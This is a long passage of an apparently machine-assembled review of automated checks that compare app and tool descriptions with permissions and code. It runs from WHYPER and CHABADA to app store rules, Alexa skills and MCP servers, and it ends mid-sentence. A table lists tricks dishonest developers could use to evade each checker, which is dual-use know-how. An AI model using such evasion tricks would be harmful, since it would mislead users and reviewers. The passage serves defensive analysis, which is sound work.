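The attention model improves even more when the dataset changes. Alecakir and colleagues built DesRe from apps that request contacts, the microphone or storage, and they credited the better results to consistent labels. But about 7% of the DesRe microphone sentences explain the permission, compared with 1.3% in the AC-Net data, and that difference alone makes a high PR-AUC easier to reach. It can't fully explain the improvement, because the storage score also rose, from 0.58 to 0.74, even though explanations of storage were rarer in DesRe.

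The datasets use different standards for what counts as an explanation. Recording video is not labeled as a reason to use the microphone in WHYPER, but it is in AC-Net, and Android requires the microphone permission for a video recording app. Both datasets count sharing through social media as a reason to read contacts. Alecakir and colleagues rejected that reason because an app can pass the item to the social media app, which reads contacts itself. By that reasoning, WHYPER's yoga sentence would probably not count as an explanation either.

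AC-Net's labels also cover groups of permissions, so the contacts label includes permission to change contacts and to see the accounts on the phone. Its annotators labelled the same apps for every group, including apps that may never have requested those permissions. Ranking the systems fairly would require running them all on the same descriptions with the same labels. Alecakir and colleagues could not run AC-Net on DesRe because AC-Net's code was not public.

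### When most apps ask for too much

A system that learns from permission requests learns which permissions developers usually ask for, which may be more than their apps need. Suppose 40 torch apps in AutoCog's training set promise to turn the phone into a "bright torch", and 36 of them collect precise location for advertisers. That is 90% of the apps, above AutoCog's 85% cut-off for that permission. If "bright torch" is also among the 500 best noun phrases, AutoCog will learn to accept turning the phone into a bright torch as a reason to request precise location, and it won't flag the next torch app that makes the same promise and collects the same data.

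Once a noun phrase has qualified, four app descriptions are enough to establish a pair for the contacts or camera permission, provided all four apps request that permission. For the calendar permission, two are enough.

Qu and colleagues acknowledged the problem. If many antivirus apps request permission to list running apps, they wrote, AutoCog may treat the word "antivirus" as an explanation for that permission even if the two are not directly related. They added that this could be an advantage, since AutoCog might find real connections that readers miss. Readers found an explanation for the permission in 2% of descriptions, and AutoCog found one in 18%. By the readers' standard, at most one in nine of AutoCog's acceptances was right. Some of the others may reflect a real technical need, but AutoCog's counts are not enough to tell whether apps need the permission or many developers request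 it out of habit.

The Graz network has the same weakness. It learned to associate the word "weather" with the location permission, though a weather app could ask its user to type in a town. For Lieferheld, a German food delivery app, it scored the storage permission at 71% although the description contained no hint of it. The description did explain the camera permission, and Feichtner and Gruber attributed the storage score to the many apps that request both.

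Human labels aren't copied directly from permission lists, but they are expensive and can reflect the same habit. AC-Net's annotators often treated sharing on social media as a reason to read contacts, so the attention model learned to associate "share" and "facebook" with reading contacts.

The best reply is that widespread over-requesting makes a checker too lenient about common permissions but does not make an uncommon request look normal. If nearly all torch apps request location and one in 200 requests contacts, a warning about contacts is as informative as before, but the lack of a warning about location is little evidence that the app needs it. PACS, a system that Alecakir and colleagues describe, sorts apps into ten categories using their descriptions and reviews, finds the usual permissions in each, and treats any other request as suspicious. CHABADA applies a similar idea to what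 apps do in their code.

These systems can also flag an honest app because it does something new. The first app that let users put out a virtual candle by blowing into the microphone would have looked like an outlier. Even a clear sentence in the description might not have removed the warning, because AutoCog accepts only phrases close to those that enough earlier apps had used.

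## CHABADA and TAPVerifier, which compare the description with the code

WHYPER and AutoCog don't analyze the code, so both pass an app that misuses a permission its description explains, like the eavesdropping voice-notes app. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2015) give a similar example in *Towards Automatic Generation of Security-Centric Descriptions for Android Apps*, in which a navigation app and a spyware copy of it request the same location permission. The navigation app sends the user's position to a map server with the user's approval, while the copy secretly sends it to an attacker.

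Reading an app's code isn't enough to tell whether the app is honest, because honest and dishonest apps often do the same things. WhatsApp sent users' contacts to a server when they first set it up, and some games took payment by premium text message. Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues (2014) used these examples in *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* to argue that an app should be judged by whether it behaves as advertised. Their system, CHABADA, compares an app's code with that of other apps with similar descriptions.

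### How CHABADA finds an app that is out of place

Throughout the winter and spring of 2013, the team repeatedly collected the 150 most popular free apps in each of Google Play's 30 categories. They dropped apps that had very short descriptions or used no protected functions, which left 22,521. One of these was London Restaurants Bars & Pubs +, a guide with a map and directions.

CHABADA first identifies the topics of the app descriptions. It removes common words and reduces the rest to their stems, so that "playing" and "player" count as one word. Then it applies latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same texts. The team set the number of topics at 30 and named them afterwards. CHABADA classified the London app's description as 60% "navigation and travel", 20% "food and recipes" and 14% "travel".

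CHABADA then uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to group apps with similar mixtures of topics. It tried different numbers of groups and chose 32, the number at which apps best fit their own group and least resembled neighbouring ones. It put the London app in a navigation and travel group of 1,273 apps.

CHABADA then disassembles each compiled app and lists its calls to sensitive functions, meaning those that require a permission, using the map that Felt and colleagues made for Stowaway. A call counts only if the manifest also requests the matching permission. Within each group, a one-class support vector machine learns which combinations of calls are usual. It needs only one kind of example, here apps presumed to be honest, and draws a boundary around them. Apps outside the boundary are outliers, ranked by their distance from it.

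The London app was an outlier because it made three calls that fetch the user's accounts, the phone's identifier and the phone number. It sent this data, along with the user's location, to an advertising service that its description did not mention.

CHABADA does not check whether an app's description explains a call, so it can flag an app whose description is complete. SoundCloud's description made clear that users could record audio, but CHABADA flagged it because few apps in its group did so. Many apps in the "money" group, which included casino games, passed personal data to advertisers, and CHABADA flagged two poker games in that group because they did not.

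### Outliers read by hand, and a test on malware

One of the researchers examined the top five outliers in each group, 160 apps in all. They classed 42 (26%) as malicious, meaning that the app harmed the user by doing something sensitive that its description didn't mention. Another 20 (13%) were dubious. The official app of the musical *Wicked*, for example, could record audio, but its description gave no reason. The remaining 98 (61%) were benign.

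Many of the malicious apps, including one called "Mosquito Repellent – No Ads", contained an advertising library that collected phone numbers, locations and email accounts. Some of the benign apps had ended up in the wrong group. A keyboard app whose description focused on the languages it supported was grouped with language-learning apps, and a game about a pet hamster was grouped with religious wallpapers.

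Three in five of CHABADA's flags were wrong, which would irritate developers, but an app store could tolerate this error rate. A benign app took about two minutes to check and a bad one up to five, so one person could check all 160 flagged apps in little more than a working day. The classifications are less certain than the counts suggest because they depend on a single co-author's judgment, a risk the researchers acknowledged.

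The team also tested CHABADA on known malware. The samples came without descriptions, but many were altered copies of legitimate apps, so the team used descriptions from matching or very similar listings on Google Play. This produced a set of 172 malicious apps with English descriptions. CHABADA, whose training data included no malware, flagged 56% of them and 16% of the apps presumed benign.

The descriptions contributed to this result. Detection fell to 24% when the team put all the apps into one group and was 47% when they used Google Play's own categories, with about the same rate of false alarms. But the test mostly compared malicious code with descriptions written for honest apps, so it gives little idea of how CHABADA would do against someone who wrote a description to fit the malware.

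CHABADA would also overwhelm an app store with false alarms. If 100 of every 10,000 apps were malicious, it would flag 56 of them and 1,584 of the 9,900 benign ones, so only about 3% of its warnings would be correct.

Kuznetsov, Gorla and colleagues (2014) improved the method in *Mining Android Apps for Anomalies*. They gave each call a weight that depends on how rare it is in its group:

weight = log(apps in the group ÷ apps in the group that make the call)

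In a group of 500 apps, a call that 450 apps make would get a weight of about 0.1, and one that only five make would get 4.6 (using natural logarithms). Sending text messages therefore counts for much more than using the Internet. The new version flagged the New York Jets football team's official app, which could send text messages and run system commands, both rare among sports apps.

They also removed outliers before training the malware detector, so that unusual apps would not distort its model of normal behaviour. Detection rose to 74%, and false alarms fell to 11%. A looser setting caught 81% of the malware, with 19% false alarms.

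The fall in false alarms is partly due to how the test was set up. Kuznetsov and colleagues removed the outliers from the benign apps they tested on as well, and those are the benign apps most likely to set off an alarm. In use, such apps would fall into what the team calls a "grey area", suspicious but unclassified, and somebody would still have to check them.

### TAPVerifier and the alarms it removes

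Yu and colleagues identified two common causes of unnecessary alarms from AutoCog. A developer may explain a permission in the privacy policy instead of the description, or may request a permission that the code never uses. Their system, TAPVerifier, checks for both and removes AutoCog's alarm if it finds either.

TAPVerifier searches a policy for sentences that use any of 109 verbs, such as "collect", "store" and "share", and identifies the information each sentence is about. It detects negations, so a promise not to collect something isn't counted as a statement that the app collects it. It then compares the information with the resources each permission protects, using the same Wikipedia-based measure as AutoCog. TAPVerifier also analyses the policies of the outside libraries it recognises in the app, including advertising libraries.

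To analyze the code, TAPVerifier builds a graph of how the app's functions call one another and how data moves between them. If it finds no function call or data request that needs a permission, it treats that permission as over-declared.

The team ran TAPVerifier on 1,197 randomly chosen apps from Google Play. The figures below show how many of AutoCog's alarms each source removed. The totals are sums of the team's counts.

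| Permission | AutoCog alarms | Removed by the app's policy | Removed by library policies | Removed by the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write to storage | 582 | 109 (19%) | 39 (7%) | 64 (11%) |
| List accounts | 463 | 29 (6%) | 0 | 234 (51%) |
| Approximate location | 243 | 51 (21%) | 152 (63%) | 55 (23%) |
| Precise location | 203 | 40 (20%) | 133 (66%) | 39 (19%) |
| Camera | 201 | 30 (15%) | 0 | 82 (41%) |
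| Start with the phone | 184 | 0 | 0 | 29 (16%) |
| Read contacts | 98 | 26 (27%) | 54 (55%) | 16 (16%) |
| Microphone | 89 | 5 (6%) | 1 (1%) | 24 (27%) |
| Change settings | 74 | 6 (8%) | 0 | 39 (53%) |
| Change contacts | 53 | 17 (32%) | 0 | 6 (11%) |
| Read calendar | 31 | 6 (19%) | 0 | 14 (45%) |
| All | 2,221 | 319 (14%) | 379 (17%) | 602 (27%) |

The three columns overlap, so they can't be added together. For precise location they would come to 212 alarms out of 203.

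Yu and colleagues call the removed alarms false positives, but whether they are depends on what the alarm is for. In one of their examples, a yoga app requested the user's precise location, and its description gave no reason for the request. TAPVerifier removed the alarm because the app's privacy policy listed location among the data the developer "may collect and use". The policy discloses the collection but doesn't explain it, so an alarm meant to flag unexplained requests would still be correct.

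Library policies are even weaker evidence. If an app contains an advertising library whose policy mentions location, the alarm is removed, even if a different library uses the location. The team acknowledged this flaw. A torch app that passed its users' location to advertisers, like the one in the FTC case, might well have avoided an alarm this way.

Checking the code removes the alarm raised when an app requests location but never uses it. The description does lack an explanation for the request, though, which the developer should delete. An analyst looking for spyware can ignore that alarm, but it would be one of the most useful in an authoring-time check.

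TAPVerifier also makes ordinary matching errors. For example, it took "credit card number" as an explanation for storage access because the phrase resembles "SD card". Depending on the permission, 74% to 100% of its matches between an app's policy and a permission were correct. The team did not test it on malware, so the harm from wrongly removing an alarm is unknown.

### The study of 56,000 apps

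*Security-Oriented View of App Behaviour using Textual Descriptions and User-Granted Permission Requests* (Olukoya, Mackenzie and Omoronyia, 2020) uses more text and does not analyze the code. Its system collects ten kinds of text from an app's store page, including the title, privacy policy, update notes and words in the screenshots, and compares phrases from them with phrases for 66 permissions. The permissions are divided into four levels of sensitivity. If none of the text explains a permission from the two most sensitive levels, the system classes the app as probably malicious.

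The paper's abstract mentions experiments with 56,000 apps and claims that the method cuts the false positives of WHYPER, AutoCog and CHABADA by at least 87% and those of TAPVerifier by at least 57%. Both percentages come from 30 popular, benign apps, most of them Google Play "Editors' Choice" apps.

Olukoya and colleagues did not run the four earlier systems on them. They ran their own matching program three times, on different text:

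| Text used | Earlier systems it stood for | Benign apps wrongly flagged, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | WHYPER, AutoCog, CHABADA | 23 |
| Privacy policy only | TAPVerifier | 7 |
| All ten kinds | The new method | 3 |

Going from 23 wrong flags to 3 is a cut of 87%, and going from 7 to 3 is a cut of 57%, so the second claim rests on four apps. CHABADA and TAPVerifier both examine code, which this comparison left out, and WHYPER was built for three permissions, not 66. The result shows that developers explain many permissions somewhere other than the description. But none of the 30 apps was malicious, so a program that accepted everything would have raised no wrong flags, and the result can't show whether the extra text makes a checker too forgiving.

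In the larger experiments, which did include malware, the method flagged 87% of the 1,241 malicious apps for which the team could still find text on Google Play. It flagged 95% when it used text inside the app, such as button labels and hints, instead of the store page. In a test on 17,273 malicious and 5,000 benign apps, it caught 98.7% of the malware. The published precision of 96% implies that it also flagged about 14% of the benign apps, which is close to CHABADA's rate.

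The method did worse on obfuscated apps, which contain code or text scrambled to resist analysis. The malicious ones came from a dataset of known malware that the dataset's makers had obfuscated themselves. The method caught 96% of this malware with a reported precision of 90%, but malicious apps outnumbered benign ones by more than four to one, which inflates precision. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, and depending on which is right, the method wrongly flagged between a third and a half of the 1,084 benign apps.

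### Judging the moment of use, and writing the description afresh

*Correlating UI Contexts with Sensitive API Calls*, by Liu, He and colleagues, presents APICOG, a tool that judges each sensitive call by the screen on which it occurs. In a voice-notes app, for instance, a call to the microphone makes sense on a screen with a "Record" button but looks suspicious on one for choosing a colour scheme. The permission and description are the same in both cases, so a checker that compares only those two could not distinguish them. The team intends APICOG for app stores and developers looking for leaks in their apps.

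DescribeMe, a system by Zhang and colleagues, generates a second description from the code without using the developer's text. A store could show this description under the developer's own.

DescribeMe builds a graph of the app's sensitive calls and the data that passes between them. For each call, it records what triggers it, any fixed values it uses, and conditions that a user could notice, such as a tap on a button or the time of day. To keep the description short, it then replaces each pattern that recurs in many apps with a single item, and turns the result into sentences. In one example, an app fetches the phone number and the name of the phone company when the user taps "Confirm", puts them into a line of text and sends it over the network. DescribeMe can report this sequence, while a permission list would show only that the app can read the phone's status and use the Internet.

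In a user study, people could read these descriptions, and the descriptions helped them avoid malware and apps that breached their privacy. However, DescribeMe leaves the reader to judge whether an app's behaviour fits its stated purpose.

### What a dishonest developer can do

Each design leaves a different way out. The researchers acknowledged some of the tricks below, and the rest follow from how the systems work.

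| Check | The developer's trick | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Description against permissions (WHYPER, AutoCog) | Invent a feature that would need the permission | A reviewer can try the feature and find it missing |
| CHABADA | Word the description so that the app joins a group where its calls are common | The whole combination of calls has to look usual for that group |
| TAPVerifier | Admit the collection deep in a privacy policy, or hide the call so that the permission looks unused | The admission is public, and a false policy can bring legal action |
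| Ten kinds of store text | Put the explanation in whichever one users are least likely to read | The text is still open to reviewers |
| Text inside the app | Add labels that never appear on any screen | A reviewer can compare the labels with the running app |
| APICOG | Record the user on a screen where recording looks natural, and misuse the result | The call has to wait until the user opens that screen |
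| DescribeMe | Hide the call or the flow of data from the analysis | The developer's own text has no influence |

CHABADA is harder to fool with a single false sentence than WHYPER is. In a long description of a torch app, one invented sentence about flashing when a contact calls would hardly change the mixture of topics, and the API call that reads contacts would still look unusual. A developer would have to change the subject of the whole text. Gorla and colleagues noted that London Restaurants would have joined the "advertisements" group, and stopped being an outlier, if its developer had been open about the advertising. They meant this as an argument for honesty, but a topic model counts words regardless of what the sentences claim, so a description full of phrases like "no ads" and "privacy policy" could also move an app towards that group. The app could still be flagged there, since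 the researcher classed all five of the group's top outliers as malicious.

Hiding a call can make CHABADA classify an app as normal. If TAPVerifier finds no use of a permission, it removes the alarm that AutoCog has already raised, so hiding a call can make the result worse than having no code analysis.

Neither system checks whether the code contains the features claimed in the description, so neither can tell that the torch developer is lying. DCIChecker, a later system for AI agents' tools, compares the description with the code directly.

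### What an analyst can recover from the code

An analyst with only the compiled app can usually list the protected functions it calls, trace data from a source such as the address book to an exit such as the network, and find out which button or event starts the process, all without relying on the developer's honesty.

The list may be too long because, like Stowaway's, it can include calls that never run. No program can always tell which calls those are. CHABADA removes some of them by counting a call only if the manifest also requests the permission it needs. TAPVerifier uses another tool to discard code paths that cannot execute.

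It may also be too short. An app can wait until it is running to choose which functions to call, a technique called reflection, which had already caused problems for Stowaway. It can also run native code, which executes directly on the processor and which CHABADA does not analyse. Some developers wrap the whole app in a packer, which unpacks it only when it starts. TAPVerifier includes a tool that can undo this, but Olukoya and colleagues considered such obstacles serious enough to justify working without the app's code. Honest developers also use packers and obfuscation, so finding either in an app is weak evidence that its developer is dishonest.

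Running the app avoids much of this problem, because a hidden call still has to execute. But the analyst sees only what the app does during the test, so a ten-minute test will miss spyware that waits a week before it starts to record.

The navigation app and its spyware copy both read the user's position and send it to a server. The code may contain the server's address, but even a complete record of what the app does on the phone doesn't include what the server's owner does with the position.

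## Store rules that make developers justify access

WHYPER, AutoCog and their successors infer from existing text why an app might need a permission. An app store can instead ask the developer, and refuse to publish the app until it gets an answer. Google and Apple do this for phone apps. Google also does it for browser extensions and for third-party software that requests data from people's Google accounts.

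### Google Play's declaration form

Google's *Preview* (2026), which sets out Google Play's permissions policy with changes due on 28 October 2026, allows an app to request sensitive access only for current features that its store listing promotes. This rule is close to WHYPER's test, but it also requires the feature to exist.

Google's *Declare permissions for your app* describes a form that developers may also have to complete for high-risk permissions, such as reading text messages or the call log. The developer ticks the app's core functions on a list of uses that Google supports, adds any instructions the reviewers need, and links to a video that demonstrates the functions. If the app requires a login, the developer supplies a test account. Google's reviewers then decide whether a supported use requires the permission.

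The review can take several weeks, and the new app or update stays unpublished until it ends. A developer who ignores the form can't publish any changes, even to the store description. A version without the sensitive permission goes through the ordinary review and can be published within hours. Keeping an unneeded permission can therefore delay a release by weeks, even if the reviewers eventually approve it.

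Some of Google's rules limit which reasons for access are acceptable. An app may not request location solely for advertising or analytics, so a torch app that requests it for advertisers breaks the rule even if the developer discloses this in the description. A written rule stays the same when more developers break it, unlike the standard AutoCog learns from other apps.

Other rules make the developer compare the permission with a smaller alternative. Android's photo picker gives an app only the pictures the user selects, and a developer who wants access to the whole photo collection must declare why the picker isn't enough. Google plans to apply the same rule to contacts from 28 October, for apps built for Android 17 or later. This rule is much stricter than WHYPER, which accepted the yoga app's offer to share an exercise with friends as an explanation for READ_CONTACTS. Under the new rule,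 the developer would have to say why the user couldn't choose the friend in Android's contact picker, and it is hard to think of a reason.

Developers can fill in such a form without justifying the access they request. Kajabi, which provides apps for people who sell online courses, publishes answers for them to paste in. For access to images, its *Google Photo and Video Permissions Declaration Instructions* recommend saying that customers can upload photos and media if they choose to give permission. This explains why the app handles photos, but not why a picker, which also lets people upload photos, wouldn't be enough. One help page can't show how common such answers are or how often Google accepts them.

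### Apple's purpose strings

Apple requires developers to write a purpose string for each protected resource. This is a short message in the app's configuration file that the phone displays in the permission request. Android's own permission dialog does not show the developer's reason.

In Apple's talk *Write clear purpose strings*, a member of the company's review team explains the standard. Reviewers try the app as a new user would and read each request when it appears. They look for a specific explanation of how the app will use the data, with an example. In the talk's first case, a navigation app requests location access with the words "To use location," which fails because it only repeats the request. The corrected version explains that the app will work out a route and give turn-by-turn directions.

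In another failing string, a social network that shares data with advertisers promises "a better experience". The reviewer concedes that this may be true. In the repaired string, the network says that it will use the data for personalised advertising, and it could add that people who refuse will still see advertisements. A developer can therefore meet Apple's standard for the wording with a reason many users would dislike, as long as the developer states it clearly.

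Apple's *App Review Guidelines* limit requests to data relevant to the app's core functionality. Like Google's rules, they tell developers to use a picker where possible. They also forbid hidden features.

The rule on purpose strings can reveal access that the developer didn't know about. Many apps include other companies' libraries, which may contain calls to protected resources such as location. Apple tells the developer to either write a purpose string that fits the app's own use or remove those calls. Under this rule, the developer of London Restaurants Bars & Pubs +, whose advertising service received users' location and phone details, would at least have had to decide what to tell users about the location request.

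An insufficient purpose string leads to rejection, which the talk calls common among both new and experienced developers. Apple's *App Review* reports that reviewers finish 90% of submissions within 24 hours. Reviewers can notice an uninformative purpose string in that time, but they can't catch spyware that stays inactive until later.

### One purpose for each Chrome extension

Extensions add functions to the Chrome browser, and some can read the pages a person visits. Google requires each extension to have a single, narrow purpose. According to its *Extensions quality guidelines FAQ*, Google introduced the rule because unexpected changes to the browser had become users' most frequent complaint.

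The rule also helps with checking permissions, since the developer of an extension that does ten unrelated things could justify almost any permission. In the Chrome Web Store's submission form, the developer describes the extension's single purpose and then justifies each permission listed in its manifest. In *Fill out the privacy fields*, Google tells developers to delete any permission they don't require before going on. The developer must also state whether the extension runs remote code, which reviewers would not find in the submitted files. Google may reject an extension that requests broader permissions than its purpose requires, and will reject one that runs remote code the developer hasn't declared and justified.

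When Google added the form in 2020, its developer advocate Simeon Vincent said in *Announcement* (2020) that he had spent a lot of time examining extension files to work out what a developer was trying to do. He expected the form to help reviewers understand this faster, and warned that insufficient or inaccurate justifications could lead to enforcement. Google had no plans at that stage to show the justifications to users.

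One developer who replied, Guilherme Dellagustin, asked Google to put the justifications in the manifest itself, where developers could keep them under version control with the code. A colleague could then question a new permission and the reason for it together before release. With a web form, developers usually write the reason after finishing the work.

### Access to a Google account

An outside app that reads someone's Gmail or calendar uses OAuth, which lets a person give one service access to data held by another. The app requests scopes, each specifying a type of data and a level of access, such as reading calendar events or sending email. Google classifies the more revealing scopes as sensitive and the most powerful as restricted.

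Google's *Sensitive scope verification* requires developers to justify each sensitive scope in detail and explain why a narrower one wouldn't be sufficient. They must also supply a video that shows a user granting access and the app using the data. In Google's example of a good answer, a developer requests full access to users' calendars to display them on a scheduling screen, so that users can manage their schedules and sync the changes. The answer identifies the data, the screen and the benefit. It doesn't directly explain why a narrower scope would fail, although a reader can infer that syncing changes requires more than read access.

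Google's *Verification requirements* state that a request may fail if its justification is insufficient. If the scope is too broad, reviewers direct the developer to a narrower one. They also refuse scopes for unbuilt features, a common excuse for requesting more access than an app needs.

Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* lists replacements, including these:

| What the app does | Broad access | Narrower access Google suggests |
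|---|---|---|
| Sends email for the user | The whole mailbox, including permanent deletion | Sending only |
| Checks whether emails have bounced | Reading all messages | Reading headers and labels, without the message text |
| Uploads or downloads particular files | Everything in Google Drive | Files the user opens or creates with the app |

A developer connecting an AI agent to Gmail has the same choices. For example, an agent that only sends reminders does not need permission to delete every message in the mailbox.

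Google's review is also likely to be shorter if an app requests permission only to send email rather than full mailbox access. Sending email is a sensitive scope, which Google estimates takes 10 business days to review. Full mailbox access is a restricted scope, with an estimated review time of six weeks, and restricted scopes can require a yearly assessment by outside security assessors. Google says that if an app fails the review, users' access through the unapproved scopes stops working.

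Developers don't need the review for apps that are in testing, used by a few people they know, or used only within their own organisation. In the last case, the organisation's administrator may have to approve the app instead. A company could therefore build an agent that reads its employees' email without having to justify the scopes to Google.

### What an explanation does to the person reading it

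Apple's reviewers hope that a clear purpose string will lead users to make an informed decision. Users might also grant access because they were given a reason, even a bad one.

Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025), in *The Power of Words*, studied the explanations that Android apps show around permission requests. They analysed 720 sentences and 428 screenshots from the top apps on Google Play to identify kinds of phrasing and design. They then tested combinations of phrasings with 960 participants to see how the wording affected people's decisions and what people thought of those decisions afterwards. The second measure matters because a high consent rate could come from clear information or effective persuasion.

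The team wanted to give developers guidelines for writing useful explanations. A dishonest developer could follow the same guidelines, and users can't compare the explanation with the code.

A study of explanations written by a language model suggests that a justification can mislead users about a permission request. In the study, covered by Help Net Security's *AI vs. you*, the model judged permission requests and gave its reasoning. People often moved towards the model's judgment, and some ended up supporting an unsafe decision. Their choices had no consequences, so they may have been less careful than they would be on their own phones, and a developer's single sentence may persuade less than a model's argument. Even so, a user's agreement with an explanation is weak evidence that it is sound.

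### Voice assistants as a precedent for agents

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, resembles an AI agent in several ways. Outside developers extend it with programs called skills, and Alexa passes a spoken request to the skill that seems to fit. Unlike an agent skill, an Alexa skill runs as a service on a server. Users and outside researchers cannot inspect its code, and the developer may be able to change it after Amazon has approved the skill.

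*SkillVet* (Edu, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues, 2021) examined the permissions that skills request for personal data in a user's Amazon account, such as a name, address or phone number. It used 199,295 listings collected from 11 national stores in July 2020. These listings covered 112,029 different skills, many of which appeared in more than one store.

SkillVet compares each skill's permissions with its privacy policy, because the skill's code is unavailable. It classifies the link between them as complete, partial or broken, depending on how much of the requested data the policy accounts for. For example, if a pizza skill requests an address and a phone number but its policy mentions only the address, the link is partial. SkillVet uses machine learning to find the relevant statements in a policy, and must handle negations and sentences that cover several kinds of data.

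About 43% of the skills that requested these permissions, and half of the developers who requested them, followed bad privacy practices, including partial and broken links. Both figures leave out skills that requested no permissions, so the 43% doesn't apply to all Alexa skills.

Like TAPVerifier's search of privacy policies, the Alexa study measured disclosure rather than need. A skill can need an address even if its privacy policy doesn't mention it. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agent skills, lists the Alexa study among those that found developers asking for more than they need, but SkillVet couldn't establish need because it didn't observe what the skills did with the data.

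Alexa skills could also easily avoid the permission system. Edu and colleagues found skills that got personal data through account linking, in which the user signs in to the developer's own service, and others that asked for the data in conversation. A skill needs no permission to ask "What's your phone number?" and hear the answer, so a checker that starts from the permission list has nothing to compare. An AI agent can also ask its user for a password in conversation.

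Catching such questions requires talking to the skill. In *SkillExplorer*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2020) built a system that does this automatically. It extracts the phrases a skill responds to, works out what the skill is asking and generates answers to keep the conversation going. They ran it on 28,904 Amazon skills and 1,897 of Google's equivalents.

They found 1,141 skills, or 3.7%, that asked for private information without following the stores' specifications for developers. A skill can break a store's specification without contradicting its own privacy policy, although Pandey and colleagues describe the test as a comparison with declared policy. They also found 68 skills that kept listening after the user told them to stop, which neither a permission list nor a written justification would have revealed.

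The 3.7% isn't comparable to SkillVet's 43% because Guo and colleagues counted skills caught asking improperly among all those they tested, while Edu and colleagues counted faults among skills that had requested permissions. Testing a skill through conversation can also miss a question that the skill asks only after a particular answer.

Store review hadn't prevented these problems. Edu and colleagues cite earlier research in which mock skills that broke Amazon's policies passed its certification. Reporting the faults also had a limited effect. By the time they submitted their paper, 13% of the issues they had reported no longer posed a threat.

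### Asking instead of inferring

*The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android* (2021) proposes that developers declare, as part of the app, why it uses sensitive data. The researchers had earlier inferred these purposes from the libraries that apps contained and the text left in their decompiled code. The paper notes that Apple's privacy labels, which list an app's data and the purposes for it, are separate from the app itself.

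The main benefit of requiring justifications is that a checker no longer has to guess what it means when a description doesn't mention a permission. Chrome's form has a field for every permission, including the low-level ones that descriptions rarely mention, so a checker can go straight to assessing whether the answer is good enough. The form also links each justification to a specific permission, which avoids the matching errors that led WHYPER to accept ringtones as a reason to use the microphone.

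Asking developers to justify access can also produce information that store descriptions almost never contain, such as why a picker or a narrower scope would not be enough. A model could not learn this by training on more descriptions.

Even under these rules, the developer who wants access writes the justification for it. Google similarly says that only the developer has all the information needed to complete the separate form on how an Android app handles data. Google may act if it discovers a discrepancy, but to do so it needs evidence from outside the form.

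A video or a reviewer's test supplies some of that evidence. The torch developer who claims that the light flashes when a contact calls would have to build that feature. But once it works, the app can also use its access to the address book to send a copy to a server. The eavesdropping voice-notes app would also pass, because its justification would be accurate and its video convincing.

Honest developers can also give wrong answers. The developers who requested CAMERA but opened the phone's own camera app could have written, in good faith, that they needed the permission to take photographs. A reviewer watching the app take a photograph would have seen nothing wrong, but Stowaway detected the unnecessary permission request by examining the code.

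## Tool descriptions and code in Model Context Protocol servers

A language model choosing among tools has little information about them except their descriptions, whereas someone installing a torch app can ignore its description, read the permission dialog and deny the request. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the July 2026 specification, calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model decides when to use them. The model makes that decision without seeing the code.

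*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the risk with a weather tool. The tool is described as looking up the weather in a city, but its code also adds the city to a stored history, updates a profile of the user and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have had a harmless reason, such as improving later recommendations. But nothing in the description would lead a model to avoid the tool when planning a trip that its user wants to keep private.

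Android would require an app to declare the network permission before it could send data over the network. An MCP tool declares no such permissions, and MCP does not check a tool's description against its code. *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that servers often run on the user's own computer with broad privileges and little isolation. A checker has to compare the description with the code directly, because it lacks the permissions that CHABADA and TAPVerifier could use to connect them.

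### Seven ways for a description to be wrong

Shi and colleagues treat a tool as a pair, T = (D, C). D is everything the model can see, including the name and input format, and C is the code. They compare the two on functionality, written Φ, which is the job the tool does, and on effects, written Ψ, which are the changes it makes, the resources it uses and the data it sends out. A tool has a description-code inconsistency (DCI) under this condition:

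DCI(T) = (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

A tool's description is inconsistent with its code if the tool does a different job from the one described, or if it has an effect the description doesn't disclose. The first check covers any difference in functionality, whether the code does something the description omits or the description claims something the code doesn't do. The second covers only undisclosed effects, so a description that warns of a file change that never happens passes it. The weather tool passes the first check because it does look up the weather, but it fails the second.

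The paper divides inconsistencies into seven subtypes and illustrates them with variations on a tool for finding files. The first four concern functionality and the last three concern effects.

| Subtype | What the description promises | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed functionality | Searches local and cloud files | Searches local files only |
| Undeclared functionality | Searches local files | Searches cloud storage as well |
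| Misclaimed functionality | Searches for a file | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous functionality | "Process local files" | Searches for files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | Searches local files | Indexes the whole disk first |
| State mutation | Searches local files | Gives every user full access to the folder |
| Data leakage | Searches local files | Uploads the search query to a server |

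Shi and colleagues also found real tools with descriptions that were just as misleading. One was described as providing local weather forecasts but fetched exchange rates. Another was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. According to its description, a trading tool required the user to approve each order, but its code sent the order straight to the exchange.

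The boundaries between subtypes are not always clear. Saving the user's city could count as a second function or as a side effect. For resource use, the formal definition refers to a cost threshold, while the checking model's instructions mention only "excessive" consumption. One real tool in this category saved intermediate files to disk while extracting text from a document, which many programmers would consider normal.

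### How DCIChecker reads a tool

Shi and colleagues' system, DCIChecker, works on servers written in Python. It first finds the tools by looking for four patterns that programmers use to register them. In one pattern, the developer writes no separate description, and the MCP software uses the function's docstring, a note in the code that usually explains the function to other programmers. If the function has no docstring, the tool has no description. This was true of 2,170 of the 19,200 tools that DCIChecker found.

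Next, it collects the code that determines what the tool does. It starts with the function that runs when the model calls the tool and follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to a depth of three. It skips common utilities, such as those for arithmetic or reading dates. It also lists sensitive calls separately, along with any fixed web addresses they contain. These include calls that use the network, run other programs or read environment variables, where developers often keep passwords. The weather tool's analytics report would appear on this list even if the developer had put it in a helper function.

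The team chose the depth based on how far the calls went. In about 85% of the tools they analysed, the chain of local calls ended within two layers, and only 4.7% of the calls DCIChecker found at the third layer led to more of the project's own code. The depth is adequate for checking honest developers' code, but a dishonest developer could put the upload in a fourth layer.

DCIChecker then gives the description and the collected code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Language models tend to agree with the framing of a question, so DCIChecker asks it both ways:

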